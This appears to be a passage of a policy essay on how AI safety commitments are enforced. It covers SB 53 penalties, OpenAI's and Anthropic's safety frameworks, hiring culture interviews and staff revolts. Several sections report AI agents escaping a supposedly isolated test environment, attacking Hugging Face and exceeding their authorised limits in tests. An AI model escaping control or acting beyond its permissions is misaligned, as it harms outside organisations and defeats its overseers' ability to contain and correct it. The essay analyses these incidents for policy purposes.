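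The Midas Project's most practical objection was that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. A company that interprets its rule only when it wants to release a model has an obvious interest in the result. However, OpenAI may have meant the narrower rule all along and drafted it badly, which is easy to do when writing rules for systems it has not built yet.

SB 53 could treat these two possibilities differently. Its ban on misleading statements has an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Section 22757.15 has no such exception for failing to follow the framework. If a court accepted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's honest belief in its own reading might protect its statements about complying, but not the release itself. That belief could still lower the penalty if the court considered it when judging severity.

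OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. This policy is normal for a prosecutor and fair to a company that may have done nothing wrong, but it also means other AI companies cannot tell whether the state examined the release and found no breach, or never examined it. By mid-November 2026 the attorney general had announced no case over the release.

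OpenAI has since changed its rules. In May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices match SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Separating the documents makes the legal duties easier to find, but it may also let the company argue that its other promises are voluntary. In August the company began to rewrite the Preparedness Framework as well, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

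### What a breach would cost

SB 53's penalties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day. The maximum penalty for one violation is therefore less than a day's revenue for any of them.

For OpenAI it is much less. The company's chief financial officer put its annualised revenue at more than $20 billion for 2025, shortly before the release of GPT-5.3-Codex:

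$20 billion ÷ 365 = about $55 million a day

$1 million ÷ $55 million = about 0.018 days, or 26 minutes

Whether a penalty deters a company depends on how much the company would gain from the breach. Suppose a new model will bring in $3 million a day in profit and a required safeguard would delay its release by 30 days. The company would gain up to $90 million by skipping the safeguard, so a $1 million penalty would fall far short of deterring it, even if punishment were certain. For the expected penalty to match that gain, the state would have to prove 90 violations at the maximum of $1 million each, or 900 if the chance of punishment were 10 percent.

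The chance of punishment depends heavily on what the attorney general can find out. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, points out that SB 53 does not require outside auditors to check that companies follow their frameworks. Illinois has addressed this gap with a law on audits. An audit could deter more breaches than a higher fine if it raised the chance of detection from very low to fairly high.

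Large developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the public cannot obtain these reports through records requests, according to CalMatters (2025). The reports go to legislators and the governor, and may omit what the company calls trade secrets. Outside groups like the Midas Project must therefore rely mainly on what companies publish.

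The reporting duty did not apply to the most serious incident so far. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They had escaped from a supposedly isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California did not consider the attack serious enough to trigger the duty, which covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. KQED adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

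Reporting an incident and following a framework are separate duties, however. If OpenAI had broken a rule in its framework while running the test, SB 53 could in principle penalise the breach even though the company had no duty to report the attack.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had lobbied against as a bill a year earlier. It wanted developers to have to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements. Darren Kimura, the head of a company that sells AI control systems, thinks the new rules might both protect the public and burden smaller competitors (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

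Even a much larger fine might not influence the person who decides to release a model. Like the plant manager who kept the old filters, an executive may get the credit for an early release while the company pays the penalty. SB 53's penalties fall on the developer, but Florida named Altman personally as a defendant when it sued OpenAI in June 2026 over alleged harm to ChatGPT users (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). That case concerns users' safety, so it does not test whether an executive can be liable for breaking a safety framework.

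### Changing the promise instead of breaking it

*California SB 53* (2025) also allows a company to remove commitments from its framework if it does not want to keep them. The law gives a large developer that materially changes its framework 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, but it does not require the new version to be as strict as the old one. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, described the law's demands as little more than adopting a safety plan of your choice, being honest about it, and changing it when you need to.

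Anthropic substantially changed its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 24 February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version linked each level of dangerous capability to specific safeguards. Anthropic committed to pause developing and deploying its models if it could not put the required safeguards in place before the models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 dropped this pledge, and the company no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

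When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of the policy in 2026, it wrote that it had learned a lot about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years. It wanted to keep what had worked and be more open about its decisions. Its main argument for dropping the pledge was that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to study the most advanced models.

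The argument is reasonable if a pause by Anthropic would only let a less careful company take its place. Critics reply that a pledge to pause matters most when competitors are close behind, since a company with a large lead gives up little by stopping. They also worry that if each company makes its caution depend on the others, all of them can continue while each says it would prefer to stop.

Whether a pause would have reduced the danger depends on how competitors and governments would have reacted. Competitors might have taken Anthropic's customers and carried on, or a public pause by a leading company might have led governments to act. Anthropic never had to pause under the old pledge, so there is no direct evidence.

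The new version also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for its safety work, and regular Risk Reports, some of which outsiders review. These make it easier to see what the company is doing. But a company that accurately reports a serious risk has kept its promise to report, even if it then goes ahead despite that risk.

The change shows that when a law enforces promises companies write for themselves, a company can avoid a penalty by weakening its promise. Suppose a company has promised a safeguard and finds that it would take six months to build. Releasing the model without the safeguard risks a penalty, but the company can release the same model legally if it first amends its framework and explains why. It may lose some trust among customers and staff, but it won't be fined. A high penalty could encourage companies to promise less, because every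 specific commitment gives the attorney general something to enforce.

An open amendment is still better for the public than a secret breach, because journalists, customers and legislators can see what the company has given up and respond before the release. Calvin's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex was partly that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it in advance. To make it harder for companies to avoid penalties by amending their frameworks, a regulator could require a waiting period before a weaker rule takes effect, or set minimum safeguards that every framework must meet.

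### Investigations and a lawsuit

The attack on Hugging Face led to more official action than the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. On 3 August 2026, fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wrote to Altman that OpenAI might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They asked the company to preserve its records and to stop tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced attacks until it could show that it could run them safely. They did not impose a penalty, but they warned of consequences in court if OpenAI failed to keep the records.

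California opened a formal investigation in September, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. At about the same time, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, according to Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026). No finding against any company from the FTC inquiry has become public.

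Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state claims that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. The state also claims that the company's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. Press accounts of the suit do not mention a claim under SB 53.

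The claim about misleading statements is the closest California has come to punishing an AI company for a broken safety promise. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta says OpenAI assured the public that its testing took place under strict controls and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. To win on this claim, the state must show that OpenAI's public statements differed from what it did, but it does not have to settle what a threshold in the Preparedness Framework means.

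Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the state's investigators its agents had escaped its control more than 80 times during tests, although it had made only 27 of these cases public. If these figures are correct, an outsider relying on the company's publications would have known of about a third of the incidents at most. The larger figure counts escapes during tests, not confirmed attacks on other organisations.

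OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to its published technical reports and strengthened safeguards. The objection about unequal treatment deserves an answer, because the public learned in the same months that AI systems from Anthropic and Meta had also entered other organisations' systems without permission. Cheng (2026) reported in September, in *Rob Bonta*, that the attorney general was looking very closely at both OpenAI and Anthropic. If he acts only against the company with the most publicity, others may conclude that their best protection is to disclose less.

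The fines in the California suit could be small. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. If it counted a violation for every customer who relied on a misleading statement, the total could be far higher.

The remedies other than fines matter more. Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which would reduce the gain from a breach. He also wants a court to order the company to change its practices. SB 53's penalty section provides only for a fine, which may be one reason to sue under the older laws. In Florida, Attorney General James Uthmeier has asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from working on its most advanced models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's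 *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Such an order could cost the company much more than a fine.

In response to the incidents, OpenAI has assigned about 7,000 graphics processors to a review of its agents' past behaviour, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to Infobae. Two days of the review cost as much as the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. OpenAI might have reviewed its agents even without an investigation, to repair its systems and reassure customers, so the expense can't be attributed to legal pressure alone.

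No court has yet ruled on California's claims. The suit also doesn't show how companies behave when they expect a penalty, since the state brought it after the attack. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta blames a culture inside OpenAI that puts growth and fast model development ahead of safety. If he is right, the cause lies partly in what OpenAI's employees learned from each other and what their managers rewarded. A court can more easily order a company to isolate its tests and monitor its agents than make its engineers take a colleague's warning seriously.

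### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Safety frameworks are supposed to lead to this kind of decision.

Fear of penalties could explain the decision. The fifteen attorneys general had written to Altman eight weeks earlier, and California was already investigating. Another incident so soon after the attack on Hugging Face would have strengthened prosecutors' case, since OpenAI could no longer have called the danger unforeseen.

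The other routes could explain it equally well. OpenAI may have hired people who refuse to approve a model that fails its tests. After the attack in July, staff may have learned from colleagues to treat a bad result as a reason to stop. Some colleagues had spent the summer containing rogue agents, and team members may have felt they owed it to them not to release another risky model.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back. A business that gives an AI agent access to some of its files wants the agent to stay out of the rest. A model that often exceeds its permissions is a poor product, so OpenAI might have held it back even if no employee had cared about safety and the company had faced no threat of prosecution.

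A comparison with GPT-5.3-Codex does not show whether official pressure led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in September. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex in February despite a dispute about its safeguards. Official pressure grew between the two decisions, but so did the abilities of the company's models and its experience of what they could do. The test results also differed. In February OpenAI maintained that its model had passed, whereas in September its own tests had found the problem.

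Internal records could help explain the decision by showing who first objected to the release, whether managers discussed lawsuits or customers, and whether anyone had to overrule a colleague who wanted to go ahead. The fifteen attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve similar evidence about its earlier tests, including any concerns, complaints or recommendations about additional safeguards.

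## Hiring screens at AI companies

Someone at OpenAI had to read the test results for GPT-6.1 Astra and judge that they were bad enough to justify a delay. An AI company can try to hire people who would make that judgement even when it costs them money. Anthropic does this more visibly than its competitors, by interviewing every candidate about values.

### Anthropic's culture interview

Anthropic asks applicants about their motives as early as the application form. According to Fortune (2025), they had to answer "Why Anthropic?" in 200 to 400 words, without help from AI.

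Axios' *Scoop* made the culture interview widely known in August 2026. A nominated employee conducts it, using questions the company suggests but does not fully script. Candidates have to describe a moral dilemma they have faced and how they handled it. One applicant also recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic someday gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Others remembered only a general question about safety trade-offs that could reduce revenue.

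The loose script probably explains the difference, but it also makes candidates hard to compare, because it is easier to sound principled when asked about a drop in revenue than when asked about losing everything.

One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, that they had told the interviewer they would not be happy if the stock went to zero. They wanted to do good while building a business that could sustain itself. "The interviewer didn't seem to like that answer," the candidate wrote. Nobody has verified this account, and it is unclear whether the answer led to a rejection. The answer was probably honest, since almost anyone would be unhappy to lose a fortune. An interviewer who marks it down favours the few people who don't care about money and those who pretend not to. Asking what candidates would do would be more useful than asking how they would feel, because an employee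 can hate losing money and still refuse to approve an unsafe release.

Accounts differ on how old the practice is. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said in a video from about 2024 that the company had had a culture interview "since day one". Two former employees told Axios that the stock question was not previously part of the process, while posts on Blind indicate that candidates were being asked it in 2025. These accounts are compatible if the interview is old and the question is newer. Axios links the question to chief executive Dario Amodei's reported concern about whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons.

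Bloomberg reported on Anthropic's recruiting in May. In a broadcast about the story, its journalists said the culture interview at many companies is a quick check that the candidate isn't odd. By contrast, they said, Anthropic wants people who think differently and push back, but also has a very definite idea of its own culture and looks for people who fit it. An interviewer may find it hard to apply both standards to a candidate who pushes back against Anthropic.

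### What other companies look for

OpenAI's *Interview guide* lists "alignment with our mission and values" among the qualities the company looks for, along with collaboration, effective communication and openness to feedback. It recommends that candidates read the company's charter, but it does not describe a separate round on values. Candidates take a skills assessment and then spend four to six hours in final interviews, which focus on their area of expertise. Interviewers can still ask about safety, and candidates for safety teams can expect such questions.

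The other large developers have published less about safety as a hiring criterion. Google, which owns Google DeepMind, has long told applicants it looks for "Googleyness", a loose term for traits such as working well with others and being comfortable with ambiguity. Meta adopted six company values in 2022, including moving fast and living in the future, but none mentions safety. Job advertisements from xAI have asked applicants to show their ability through a statement of exceptional work. None of the three appears to have publicly described an interview in which every candidate must weigh safety against money.

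Dario Amodei believes that Anthropic's reputation among job candidates can change how its competitors behave. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a company has heard the same reason five times, he says, it "gets really sick of it" and soon has a team doing the same thing (Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*). This is Amodei's own account, however, and competitors may adopt a practice in name only.

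### Screening for values and screening for security

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that someone could get a job there under a false identity to reach confidential information, and that outsiders could pressure employees into sharing it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A culture interview does not protect against such spying, but an employer can check identity documents and work histories before hiring. After hiring, it can limit which files each person may open and log who opens them.

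This kind of vetting can itself fulfil a safety commitment, because AI companies usually promise in their safety frameworks to protect a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy.

The same person can pass one of the two screens and fail the other. A spy with a well-prepared story may do very well in a culture interview. An engineer who would gladly see the company's stock fall to zero for the sake of safety may also be willing to copy internal documents if she thinks the company is hiding a danger. The security team would treat that as a leak, even though her interviewer would have considered her principled.

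Security measures also limit what honest employees can find out. If only a handful of people may see a test's results, no one else can notice that the company skipped the test.

### From the interview to a delayed release

Suppose a company has promised to run a test before it releases a model, and a manager drops the test to save two weeks. The hiring screen can help keep the promise only if someone who knows about the decision realises that it breaks the safety framework. She then has to raise her objection with someone who has authority over the release, and stand by it when colleagues tell her how the delay will hurt them all. The executives in charge also have to agree to wait.

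Say that ten employees know about the dropped test and that each has a 20 percent chance of objecting, independently of the others. The chance that at least one objects is then

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = about 89 percent.

Suppose each person who knows that a test was dropped has a 20 percent chance of speaking up, independently of the others. If ten people know, the chance that at least one speaks up is 89 percent. A hiring screen that raises each person's chance to 30 percent raises that figure to 97 percent. If only two people know, the same screen raises it from 36 to 51 percent. The screen therefore adds most where few people can see the breach, but it adds less if like-minded staff all accept the same excuse for dropping the test.

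An objection causes a delay only if executives accept it. If they accept half of the objections they hear, the company with ten informed employees runs the test in 45 percent of such cases before the improvement in hiring and in 49 percent after it. If they accepted 80 percent of objections, the company would run the test in 71 percent of such cases with its original staff.

### Coaching and growth

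*Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that some candidates spend more than $4,000 on private coaching. Aline Lerner, the founder of the coaching company Interviewing.io, told Bloomberg that the expense makes sense if it raises a person's salary by $200,000. On those figures, coaching that raises the chance of an offer by two percentage points would recover its $4,000 cost within a year, on average.

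Much of this coaching is for technical interviews, but candidates can also buy help with questions about values. According to Exponent's *Anthropic Culture Guide*, which is available to paying customers, recruiters warn candidates that they can pass the technical rounds and still fail on culture. Exponent has a commercial reason to make the interview sound difficult.

Candidates can easily prepare for the stock question because it has been publicised. In the cashier example, coaching removed about three quarters of the screen's benefit. The effect at Anthropic could be smaller, because a good interviewer can ask follow-up questions, unlike a printed questionnaire. It could also be larger, because the candidates are clever, the rewards are very large and nobody can check the answer to a hypothetical question.

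Growth strains the interview in a different way. Pasricha reported in *Pro Weekly* that Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 employees within a year. Fore put the number at 5,300 by December 2026. Even if all 300 had stayed, about 94 percent of the staff would have joined since then.

If Anthropic hired 2,000 people in a year and gave five candidates a culture interview for each post, it would need to hold 10,000 interviews. An employee who conducted two a week for 45 weeks could do 90, so the company would need about 110 such interviewers. Many of them would be recent recruits. The lasting influence that Schneider's model attributes to founders could therefore weaken, because the selection criteria could drift further with each round of hiring.

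The mix of jobs also changes as a company grows. In August Anthropic was advertising about 90 jobs in sales and just over 60 in AI research and engineering. Salespeople rarely see safety test results, but may well press for an early release.

In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic said the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre. Five anonymous sources cannot represent more than 5,000 employees, and former employees may be more critical than those who stayed.

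The pool of applicants may also be changing. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and some prominent members of that community have openly broken with the company. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. If people with that view no longer apply, interviewers cannot select them, however good the interview questions are.

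### Shares worth millions

Anthropic went public in November 2026. At the initial price of $83 a share, the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million, according to Fore, and an estimated 598 employees other than the founders had more than $100 million each. A recent recruit may own a small fraction of the average stake. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* adds that taxes, vesting conditions and staged limits on selling determine how much money staff can take out and when. Shares vest when the employee has stayed long enough to own them outright.

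The stock question therefore concerns a real conflict of interest. If a delayed release lowers the share price by 1 percent, an employee with $40 million in shares loses $400,000 on paper. That is about a year's base salary for a senior software engineer at the company, which advertised pay of $320,000 to $405,000 in August. Her colleagues lose money too, so they have a reason to hope she keeps quiet.

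Wealth can also make it easier to object. Someone who has sold enough shares to live on has little to fear from dismissal, whereas a recruit whose shares have not vested could lose nearly everything she joined for. The company's most outspoken critics might therefore be among its richest employees, provided they have few enough shares left not to mind a fall in the price. Dario Amodei has reportedly worried that so much money also makes it harder to retain people who are committed to the mission.

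### A few people decide

Employees at Anthropic have little formal power over a release. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed before selling shares, a company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board. Employees receive a special class of shares that can vote only on certain matters.

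Those limited votes may still matter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the S-1 as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If so, the hiring screen helps determine who votes. Staff who joined because they trust the founders might side with them against the trustees, even if the trustees were asking for more caution.

The question about stock describes a company that gives up its AI ambitions for safety. Amodei wrote at the end of November that he considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the company will not slow down on its own. Employees who would accept their stock becoming worthless may therefore never have to, because the people who would decide to stop do not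 expect to do so.

Anthropic's leaders can point to decisions that put money at risk. They refused to give the American military unrestricted use of the company's technology, which lost the company government contracts, and they limited access to Mythos, its model most capable of cyberattacks. Amodei says the company has given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead. Axios notes that the net cost is unclear. Anthropic's app, for instance, rose to first place in the American app store charts after the dispute with the military.

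### Departures as selection in reverse

Resignations can undo the effect of a hiring screen. If 5 members of a team of 20 would object to a skipped test and 3 of them resign, the share of likely objectors falls from 25 percent to about 12 percent. Replacements can restore that share only if the screen identifies applicants who would object.

Seven employees left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan that the seven left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Amodei and Sam Altman.

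Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 concerned the company's pledge of computing power for safety research. In July 2023 OpenAI had set up the Superalignment team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. Sutskever left in the same week as Leike. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Jeremy Kahn then reported in Fortune, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share. OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month.

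OpenAI had selected the right kind of person for this commitment. Leike noticed the shortage of computing power, objected and was willing to resign, but he did not control how it was allocated. A breach of the pledge was also hard to prove, because OpenAI had not said how much computing power the team would get in its first year.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he gave up his equity to leave. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and its shares vest only after six. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported, however, that he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors. He was worried about the corners people would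 cut as the pressure grew. His resignation is therefore not evidence that Anthropic broke a commitment.

The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* contrasts Coxon with earlier researchers who quit over safety, typically after years in the job and with their shares already vested. Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, but he gave up a stake in Anthropic because of his safety concerns, which is close to what candidates are asked to imagine in the stock question. If the interview helped select him for that willingness, Anthropic benefited from it for the four months he worked there.

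Coxon's posts also suggest a limit to what a values screen can do. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken the risks to heart, while people at Anthropic understood them well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they felt they had to get there first (Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed the posts in Turkish). This is one man's impression of two large companies. But if he is right about Anthropic, its interviewers have found people who worry about AI, and those people have decided to hurry because of that worry. A company that wants staff who will accept a delay has to ask candidates specifically about that.

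Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger's reply shows that someone can share much of a critic's diagnosis and remain in a senior post. Whether he does more for safety by staying depends on whether his colleagues and superiors act on what he tells them.

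Retention figures are weak evidence of how well hiring screens work. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 80 percent of Anthropic's recruits stayed for at least two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. Such estimates rely on career profiles that people may update late, and these predate most of Anthropic's growth. They also count everyone equally. A company that keeps 80 of 100 recruits may have lost 20 people who disliked the commute or the 20 most likely to object to a bad decision. Employees may also stay only because they are waiting for their shares to vest.

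### How a company could test its screen

No AI company appears to have published evidence that its interviews predict how people behave once hired, though Anthropic hires enough people to test whether its own do.

Interviewers would first have to ask every candidate the same questions and record a score before anyone made a hiring decision. The company would then draw lots among the borderline candidates, to include some people with lower scores and so reduce range restriction. Managers would not see the scores, because a manager who knows that a recruit scored badly may watch her more closely.

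Serious breaches are too rare to serve as the outcome. Researchers could instead plant errors in the records of safety tests, such as omitting a run the framework requires, and count who reports them. The company should tell staff in advance that it occasionally does this, as many employers do before sending fake phishing emails. If the true correlation between interview scores and reporting were 0.15, the same as that between integrity tests and employers' records of misconduct, the study would need about 350 recruits to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Outside researchers could also ask recruits in confidence whether they had paid for coaching, and check whether scores were less accurate for those who had paid.

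The stock question is about sacrifice, but an employee gives up almost nothing by reporting a planted error. The researchers could therefore promise some teams a bonus for finishing on time and plant an error that would take a week to fix. An employee who reported it would expect to lose the bonus for herself and her colleagues. After the study, the company could pay everyone the bonus anyway.

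## Peer norms and mutual commitments at AI companies

Peer norms are the expectations that colleagues uphold by approving or disapproving of each other's conduct. They can strengthen or undermine a safety commitment, whatever the written rules require. For example, if an employee reports a planted error and her team loses its bonus as a result, how her colleagues treat her afterwards will influence whether she reports a real error.

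### What colleagues can do about a skipped test

Suppose a company's safety framework requires a five-day test for dangerous biological knowledge before each release. In a team with a strong norm of following the framework, nobody calls a model ready while the test is still running. If a manager wants an exception, his colleagues ask what is different about this model and write down his answer. If he drops the test anyway, someone reports it, and the rest of the team doesn't shun her for doing so. As a last resort, the engineers can jointly refuse to prepare the release.

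Joint refusal is the hardest step, because an engineer who refuses alone may lose her job without delaying the release. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how much can depend on one person when people wait for others to act first. In a group of ten engineers, the first might refuse whatever the others do, the second if at least one other refuses, the third if at least two others do, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. The first refusal would bring in the second engineer, the second would bring in the third, and eventually all ten would refuse. But if the second engineer needed two others instead of one, the first would refuse alone and the release would go ahead, even though only one engineer's willingness to refuse had changed.

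A company can therefore prevent a refusal, even unintentionally, by losing one engineer. The engineers also have to know each other's views, because an objection kept private can't encourage a colleague who is unwilling to refuse alone.

Colleagues can enforce the opposite norm just as effectively. If a team prides itself on never missing a release date, it may treat the engineer who insists on all five days like the cashier who insists on the second count.

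### Evidence on safety culture

Nuclear power stations and airlines have long surveyed their staff about safety culture, meaning what they take for granted about risk and about raising concerns. No AI company appears to have published such a survey.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asks outside experts to grade AI companies. In its July 2025 index, Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. The institute also found that OpenAI was the only company that had published its full whistleblowing policy. The graders worked mostly from documents, so they could read the official procedures for reporting a concern but not observe how teams treated employees who used them.

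The remaining evidence comes from the testimony of current and former staff and from episodes in which many employees acted together in public. Those episodes concern large disputes, so they may be weak evidence of how a team handles routine problems such as an unfinished test.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the US Defense Department started Project Maven, which used software to pick out objects in drone footage. Google supplied some of the technology, and its involvement became public in March 2018. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and promise never to build technology for warfare. About a dozen resigned. In June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Days later Pichai published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance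 that violates international norms.

Only about 5 percent of the workforce signed, but the signatories included people whose skills Google needed and could not easily replace. Giving way was also fairly cheap, because the contract was reportedly worth about $9 million to Google at that point, although some managers expected much larger ones to follow. Pichai said Google would continue to work with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

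In February 2025 Google removed the pledge. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

The norm did not last, partly because the staff changed. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 80,000 employees at the end of 2017 and about 183,000 at the end of 2024. Even if nobody had left, more than half of the later workforce would have joined after the protest began. New employees could read the principles, but most had not seen colleagues refuse work to get them adopted.

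Keeping the pledge had also become more expensive. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Google as one of four companies to share cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion. Competitors meanwhile relaxed their own rules. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and that November Meta and Anthropic both opened their models to American defence agencies. Google employees who objected in 2018 could hope that the industry would follow, but by 2025 it had moved in the opposite direction.

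Protest had become riskier too. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The company said the employees had disrupted its offices. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, Google lost some of the people most willing to act first.

Some employees may have changed their minds about military work after Russia invaded Ukraine. The public record does not show how much each of these causes contributed. Still, the pledge stood for more than six years, longer than any AI company's safety framework has existed. Staff pressure produced a real commitment, but the company's leaders kept the power to withdraw it, and by 2025 they no longer expected staff to revolt if they did.

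### The staff revolt at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board governed the non-profit that controlled the company, and its legal duty was to the non-profit's mission rather than to investors. Dismissal was the heaviest formal penalty the board could impose, and Altman was the company's most senior employee.

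The penalty against Altman lasted five days. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire him and the rest of the staff. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman returned, and all but one of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

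The revolt spread as Granovetter's model predicts, and signing was unusually safe. Microsoft's offer meant that signatories would still have jobs if the threat failed. Once several hundred people had signed, it was riskier not to sign and be one of the few employees left.

Many employees were loyal to Altman and thought the board had treated him unfairly. The directors had given no example of what he had concealed, so the dismissal did not meet most standards of procedural justice. A later investigation by the law firm WilmerHale partly supported the employees' view. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, and that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust rather than worries about product safety.

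The employees also had a lot of money at stake. Investors were about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. If the staff left and the company collapsed, their shares would be worth little.

Helen Toner, one of the departing directors, has described staff as supporting Altman under pressure as well as out of loyalty. In 2024 she said that people inside the company were given the impression that it would be destroyed unless he came back, and that some feared retaliation if they did not support him. She also said that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the staff reversed a penalty that the board had good reason to impose.

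These accounts are compatible, since an employee can admire her boss, need the money and fear being the odd one out. Comparing people who had few shares with people who had many could reveal more, but OpenAI has published no breakdown by shareholding.

The revolt showed that OpenAI's employees could overrule the company's highest authority within a week. In principle they could stop an unsafe release in the same way, but in 2023 loyalty, money and a competing job offer all gave them reasons to revolt. Refusing to release a model would probably lower the value of everyone's shares, and probably no company would offer 700 jobs to people who had just stopped a profitable product.

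### What staff may say, and to whom

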